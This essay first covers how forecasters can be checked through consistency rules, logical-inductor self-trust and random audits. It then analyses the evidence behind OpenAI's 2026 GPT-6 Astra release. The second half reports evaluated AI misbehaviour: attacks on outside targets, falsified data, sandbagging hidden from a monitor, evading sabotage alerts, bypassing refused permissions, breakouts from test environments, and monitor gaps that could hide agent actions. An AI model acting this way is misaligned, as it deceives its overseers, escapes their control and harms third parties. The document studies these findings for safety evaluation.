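Comparing a predictor's forecasts with each other can also reveal mistakes immediately. If it gives a claim a 50% chance and the opposite claim a 60% chance, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use consistency rules like this one where nobody knows the right answer. For instance, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves there is a mistake but does not show which forecast is wrong.

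Strong performance does not guarantee consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 artificial positions without pawns. Rotating or reflecting such a position does not change who should win, but it changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured violations of ten rules in two ways. The *arbitrage* measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee, whatever happens, by betting against the forecasts. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

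−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero when a + b = 1 and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, the threshold the researchers used for failing a check. The *frequentist* measure is the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and a consistent set, assuming the forecaster estimated them by counting events in simulated worlds. Both measures allow for small random differences, so a model that answers 48% once and 50% the next time does not count as badly flawed.

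The researchers asked several language models, with different prompts, to forecast real events and compared each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score. They used questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Rule | Correlation with Brier score (range over two question sets and two measures) |
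|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to 100% | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| A reworded claim gets the same probability | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| "P and Q" is no more likely than P or Q alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |

Consistency with the rule about conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best, while consistency with the negation rule was an unreliable guide to accuracy. The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for individual rules, so luck may have contributed to it. Better models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 with their Brier scores on the two question sets.

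Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistency makes forecasts more accurate. They asked a model several related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts obeyed the chosen consistency rule better, but they did not reliably become more accurate or obey the other rules better. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training a model on forecasting questions also made its long-range forecasts much more consistent. Consistency may therefore be a useful sign of skill, as long as developers don't train models directly for it.

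A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rule above because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. It also fails two other rules that require probabilities to add or multiply correctly.

A forecaster can pass all ten consistency checks and still score worse than one that always says 50%. Suppose it gives each of two safeguards a 10% chance of failing within a year and treats the failures as independent. It then gives a 90% chance that each one holds, 1% that both fail and 19% that at least one fails. These forecasts are consistent. But if each safeguard really has a 60% chance of failing, the expected Brier score for the 10% forecasts is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49, nearly twice the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The correct figures (60%, 40%, 36% and 84%) are also consistent, so consistency checks can't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

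### Why a logical inductor trusts its later prices

Consistency rules usually compare forecasts made at the same time. A logical inductor also satisfies a rule that connects its present prices with its future ones. As before, P_n(φ) is the price of φ on day n. If f(n) is a later day and E_n is an average calculated with day-n prices, then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)],

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's price is already the average of the prices that the inductor expects for the later day.

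A predictor could satisfy this rule and still distrust its later self. It could price φ at 50 cents today and expect the later price to be $1 if φ is false and zero if φ is true. The average would still be 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* therefore also discusses a stronger property, self-trust, which is Theorem 4.12.4 in the original paper by Garrabrant and colleagues:

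E_n[1(φ_n) × H_n] ≳ p_n × E_n[H_n].

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. H_n is a softened test of whether the later price is above p_n. It is 0 if the later price is p_n or less, 1 if it is above p_n by at least a small margin δ_n, and rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. When E_n[H_n] is not close to zero, dividing by it shows that the inductor's present probability for φ, given that its later price for φ will be above p, is at least about p. For example, if it learns that it will later price φ above 80 cents, it raises its present price to about 80 cents or more.

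The test has to be soft because some sentences refer to their own later prices. For example, the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents" is false if its later price is above 50 cents, so trusting that higher price would be a mistake. A logical inductor's later price for such a sentence ends up so close to 50 cents that the soft test gives it almost no weight.

The idea of the proof is easier to follow with a sharp test. Let contract A pay $1 if φ is true and its later price is above p, and let contract B pay $1 if the later price is above p, whether or not φ is true. If self-trust failed, then on infinitely many days A would cost less than p times the price of B, by at least some fixed amount ε. A trader could then do the following:

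1. On day n, buy one A and sell p units of B, which brings in at least ε.
2. On day f(n), look at the price of φ. If it is p or less, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps the ε.
3. If the price is above p, the trader owes p dollars on B. The trader sells a share of φ for more than p, which covers that debt. Contract A now pays exactly when φ is true, so it covers the share of φ.

By starting a new round whenever the last one is safe, the trader would exploit the market, so self-trust cannot fail.

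The trader can see the later price as soon as it appears, but its holdings become safe only when the deductive process proves what that price was. The market's prices are the output of a program, so "the price of φ on day f(n) was 83 cents" is a theorem, and the deductive process eventually proves it. Until then, some assignment of truth values would still leave the trader owing money on B while A paid nothing.

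The argument doesn't require a proof of φ, because the trader sells φ back to the market. Self-trust therefore applies even to sentences the theory can neither prove nor disprove. It makes present prices agree with expected later prices, but evidence that later prices are accurate has to come from sentences the prover settles.

### Opinions that nothing outside ever settles

Some philosophers think that a rational person can trust later opinions even if no final answer ever arrives. Richard Jeffrey called his version of this view *radical probabilism*. On the usual account, a person learns by becoming certain of some statement, such as "the coin landed heads", and adjusting their other probabilities to fit. Jeffrey described somebody who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green without becoming certain of any statement. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism*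 (2020) connects this view with logical induction, where prices can improve before anything has been proved.

There is a good case for using other or later forecasts to correct a forecaster, even though they are uncertain. Most records of real outcomes are uncertain too, including reconstructed weather records and answers that a language model takes from the news. If forecasters could learn only from results known with certainty, most would learn very little.

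Later opinions can also expose bad forecasting without any outcome. If a price keeps swinging between 30 and 70 cents, a trader can repeatedly buy at 30 and sell at 70, and the profit does not depend on the outcome. The same idea gives a test for ordinary forecasters. If a forecaster uses all the available information, each revision should average zero given everything known beforehand. The revisions are then uncorrelated, so the average sum of their squares equals the variance of the final probability, which is at most p(1 − p) if the first probability was p.

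For questions that start at 30%, the limit is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A swing from 30% to 70% and back adds 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. One question can exceed the limit by chance, but if the average over many questions exceeds it, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

However, a forecaster who never changes a forecast passes this test easily. The forecaster who gave each safeguard a 10% chance of failing could repeat that figure every day for years, and the forecasts would be consistent and stable even though they were wrong. A logical inductor's price for a question also settles down if no outside evidence ever bears on it, but the final value can depend on how the designer set up the algorithm.

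As with a model judge, the value of a later forecast depends on what the forecaster has learned since the earlier one. Forecasters in June who have read May's incident reports can correct an April forecast, even while the question is still open. Forecasters who have only reread April's arguments may catch an arithmetic error, but will probably repeat any false assumption that everyone made in April.

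### Settling a random few

Many questions about safeguards can be settled, but doing so takes substantial resources. Lehmann notes that a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts still rewards honesty when each forecast has only some chance of being scored. For example, forecasters who predict whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to be honest about all ten if each study has some chance of being repeated.

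A developer with forecasts about 300 safeguards could check all of them for consistency and compare them with a second team's forecasts within two weeks, well inside a typical release interval. It could then choose 30 safeguards at random, without telling the forecasters which ones beforehand, and pay experts to test them. If both teams had given every safeguard a 10% chance of failing and 18 of the 30 failed, the developer would know that the teams shared a serious error, which comparing their forecasts could not have revealed. Testing works only for questions that can be answered now, so it can't settle whether a safeguard will survive next year's attacks.

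## The release of GPT-6 Astra and the evidence available at each decision

In August and September 2026, OpenAI made a series of decisions about its new model, GPT-6 Astra: how dangerous it was, whether to continue training its successors, which safeguards to add and when to release Astra. The company dated and explained most of these decisions, so readers can compare the evidence it had at each one with what came out later.

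OpenAI bases such decisions on its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. No OpenAI model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity before Astra.

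### Eight decisions in eight weeks

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident affected how OpenAI handled the model.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Outside testing was planned but had not begun, yet OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Acting on such early evidence makes sense when a false alarm causes only some delay.

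On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The report used the past tense, so the public learned of the pause after the fact. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The run was for future versions of Astra, so the decision to restart it concerned training rather than the coming release.

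*Path to Astra* also announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI would not say when most users would get the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

In September a different OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, resumed it on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Meanwhile OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes to safety concerns.

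| Decision | Evidence connected with it | Age of that evidence | What became public only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Critical level not ruled out | Internal test runs, expert assessments | A few days | Any outside test of Astra |
| 18 August: pause announced, largest run still on hold | Findings from the July incident, early tests of Astra | Weeks | OpenAI's technical report on the incident |
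| 28 August: largest run restarts | New security requirements in place | Not stated | Weaknesses that outside reviewers found in OpenAI's internal systems (22 October) |
| 1 September: Critical level confirmed | Further test runs, attacks on real software under expert supervision | At most 25 days for whatever was new since 7 August | Outside test results (3 September) |
| 3 September: rollout begins | All of the above, safeguard tests, a simulation judged by a model, outside evaluations | Mostly not stated | Corrections, follow-up tests, experience from public use |
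| After 20 September: wider training pause | One incident | Days | Further flaws that OpenAI's agents found during the pause |
| By 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Safety concerns | Not stated | |
| 1 October: training resumes | Attempts by OpenAI's own agents to break out of the rebuilt test environments | At most 11 days | The outside reviewers' findings of 22 October |

The second column lists the evidence that OpenAI or news reports linked to each decision. Other things may also have influenced the company, and some of the evidence listed for the rollout may have had little effect.

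### Capability is quicker to establish than restraint

The tests that most directly supported the Critical designation took hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and told it to break into each. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

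Like Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's simulated network, these results show that a model has an ability, even if it fails in later attempts. Success on known flaws is weaker evidence because the model may remember them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

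Even so, the designation required judgment, because the definition calls for success against "many" well-protected systems. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%, so they do not contradict OpenAI's conclusion. If OpenAI was wrong, it imposed stronger safeguards than its own rules required, which is less dangerous than imposing safeguards that are too weak.

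Showing that a model will *not* do something takes much longer. After the July incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a tempting shortcut to each, a poorly protected service outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these services in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked them.

AISI got a different result in a similar situation. It gave Astra a simulated hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access had apparently been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted maliciously towards outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

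Both results can be correct because OpenAI's and AISI's tests use different kinds of temptation. A zero in OpenAI's test is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves in AISI's, however many times OpenAI repeats its own test. OpenAI makes much the same point in a note it added to the system card on 9 September, six days after the rollout began.

### A forecast that depends on the model's own reasoning

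OpenAI also forecast how often Astra would misbehave when OpenAI's staff used it for programming, adapting the simulation method it had used for GPT-5.4. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the last step of 54,218 past tasks in a simulated workspace. Serious misbehaviour meant actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The model judge flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

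If the flags are independent, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. That calculation assumes the judge detects misbehaviour equally well in both models, which is doubtful. The judge relies on each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. On launch day OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

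If the judge catches 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious cases and raises no false alarms, the true number is about 81. If Astra also had 81, its 34 flags would mean the judge caught only 42% of them. OpenAI's evidence does not show a gap that large between the two catch rates in ordinary use, and OpenAI found that Astra's actions alone were easier to interpret than its predecessor's. But nobody can rule out such a gap from the flags alone. An audit of unflagged tasks would help, but serious cases are so rare that it would need a very large sample.

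The same problem affects tests that Astra failed. OpenAI judged the model to be below the Critical level in biology and the High level in AI self-improvement, partly because of low scores. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried this without being told to.

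### Outside testers with a few days

Several outside organisations had tested Astra before the rollout began. The launch-day version of OpenAI's system card already had sections on AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Both had worked under time pressure.

Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's rate of 0.17% is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 0.3%. But references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's evaluations, depending on the reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

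AISI could not finish testing how well people can monitor Astra during long tasks. It was also still investigating whether Astra had attacked outside targets because it recognised the simulation. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacks only in environments it has correctly identified as simulated, the 12% figure is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits.

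Four private companies searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked each request. Their result is therefore stronger evidence than the same result from an equally long search without that information, but it covers only attacks that somebody thought of before September.

An outside score can also be hard to use even when it is available on launch day. Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, using special software that rival developers cannot access. With the neutral software that the organisers provide for every model, it scored 62.7%. Neither score measures whether the safeguards will hold.

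### Evidence after the rollout

OpenAI corrected the system card on 9 and 22 September. On 9 September it clarified how its alignment tests related to Astra's training and removed a confusing chart about the model's reasoning on how people would grade or monitor it. On 22 September it fixed incorrect settings in the health tests and added results from updated versions of the alignment tests. In the updated tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused permission in 7.3% of runs, up from 5%, and Astra still never did.

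The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the decoy test has also varied. It is 48% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, 55.4% in the original system card, 56% in *Path to Astra* and 59.6% in the updated test. The sources may have used different settings or definitions of an attack. The ranking of the two models never changed, so someone choosing between them could rely on the test sooner than someone who needed the exact rate.

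METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, reported publicly on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The report came 49 days, or one full release interval, after Astra's rollout began. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

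METR researchers also published a broader assessment of public models on 20 November, 78 days after the rollout began. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines the abilities that could speed up AI research, which are also getting harder to measure, according to its full title. The assessment came too late to inform the early September release, but it can still inform decisions about the model's successors.

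### What the first users can reveal

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and programmers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

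Staged access lets a developer see how a model behaves in real use and stop the release before most people have it. How much the developer can learn depends on how many tasks the first users run and how quickly problems are found. Suppose one task in 100,000 ends in a serious unauthorised action, and automatic monitoring catches 60% of these. The developer has a 95% chance of catching at least one if the first users run 500,000 tasks, but a 26% chance if they run 50,000.

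If the actions that the monitor misses take an average of 60 days to surface, as in the earlier example of late-discovered failures, only about 4% of them would surface during a five-day first stage, so a stage that short depends almost entirely on automatic monitoring.

OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools both inside and outside the company. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. However, some requests from programmers' own software include nothing that links one step of a task to the next. For these requests, the monitor can flag a suspicious step but cannot piece together the whole task or stop it automatically. A fair comparison of flag rates between products therefore has to account for what the monitor has access to in each.

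The first users also differ from the rest, because organisations that OpenAI has vetted for security work probably write clearer instructions and watch the model more closely than most subscribers would. Their safeguards can differ too. Under the standard settings, Astra fully completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under *Daybreak Blue*, a setting for approved defenders. Finding no problems under the standard settings is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen under Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI needs new observations each time it loosens the safeguards.

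On 29 September OpenAI added information to the system card about "dots", new always-on agents that run on Astra. Millions of short conversations without trouble would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it works unattended for days.

A developer could make the early evidence more representative by running a randomized trial with ordinary subscribers who volunteer. It could give a random half of them the new model, keep the other half on the old one for two weeks, and compare problems per task between the two groups. The trial would still follow a first stage with vetted users, who can report faults in detail and are less likely to misuse the model, and would come before general release.

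### Scheduled reviews and reporting deadlines

Since August, OpenAI has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes when monitoring of its internal runs finds something worrying. If the monitoring model flags that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are alerted at once and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

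The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which suits a case where the evidence is incomplete and pausing does little harm. Its weak point is the first step, because staff can review an alert only if it is triggered. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of its internal systems and hide the sabotage, the model sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert.

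Public reporting is slower. Anthropic issues scheduled risk reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

If a company reports at regular intervals and releases a model at a random point between two reports, the next report is on average half a reporting interval away. With a report every 90 days, the average wait would be 45 days, which is most of the typical time between releases. Publishing a report with each release would remove that wait, but the report could contain only evidence from before the release and would leave out what happened in use, which a regular report can include.

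A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident cannot shorten the time before discovery. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare incident the day it found out, the Australian government would still have waited between 44 and 74 days to learn of it. To shorten that delay, a rule would have to require better monitoring or regular searches of old records. OpenAI has been conducting such a search since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

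### The argument over waiting

The best argument for a later release is that some useful evidence was already on the way. AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacks outsiders only in simulations, and had not finished its tests of monitoring. Apollo had said that its short testing period limited what it could conclude from its results. If OpenAI had waited a few weeks, it might have had answers to specific questions about a model it had placed at its own highest level of danger.

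Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that two more weeks of testing would find half of such flaws in time to fix them. Waiting then has a 5% chance of preventing the harm from the flaw, so it is worthwhile if that harm would be more than 20 times as bad as a two-week delay. A model that might help someone attack a power grid or the banking system easily meets that condition. However, there is little evidence that two weeks of testing would find half the flaws.

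One argument against waiting is that Astra can help people defend computer systems. It found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI reported them to the maintainers. In September, during a test of its own defences, the company's agents also helped uncover a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. If another developer's model will have similar abilities within a couple of months, each week of delay gives defenders one week less to prepare.

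This is a good argument for giving defenders early access but a weaker one for general release, because OpenAI could have kept Astra in the Daybreak programme for longer. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer the wider release.

Delay has other drawbacks. OpenAI says that its security work after July was very expensive and held up research, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored. During a delay, users also go without a better model for ordinary work, which is most of what they would use it for. Some evidence, such as how millions of people will use the model, exists only after a release, so waiting cannot provide it.

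Delaying the public release also does not make the developer's own use of the model safer if staff and automated agents continue to use it in the meantime. Both the July break-in and the September incident happened in OpenAI's internal tests or training, before any customer was involved. A training pause directly addresses the risk from internal use.

The value of a delay therefore depends largely on what happens during it. If nobody outside OpenAI has access, an extra month may add little evidence beyond tests that the company could have run anyway. Giving Apollo a week on top of its original three days could add more, if its researchers can design tests that Astra doesn't recognise.
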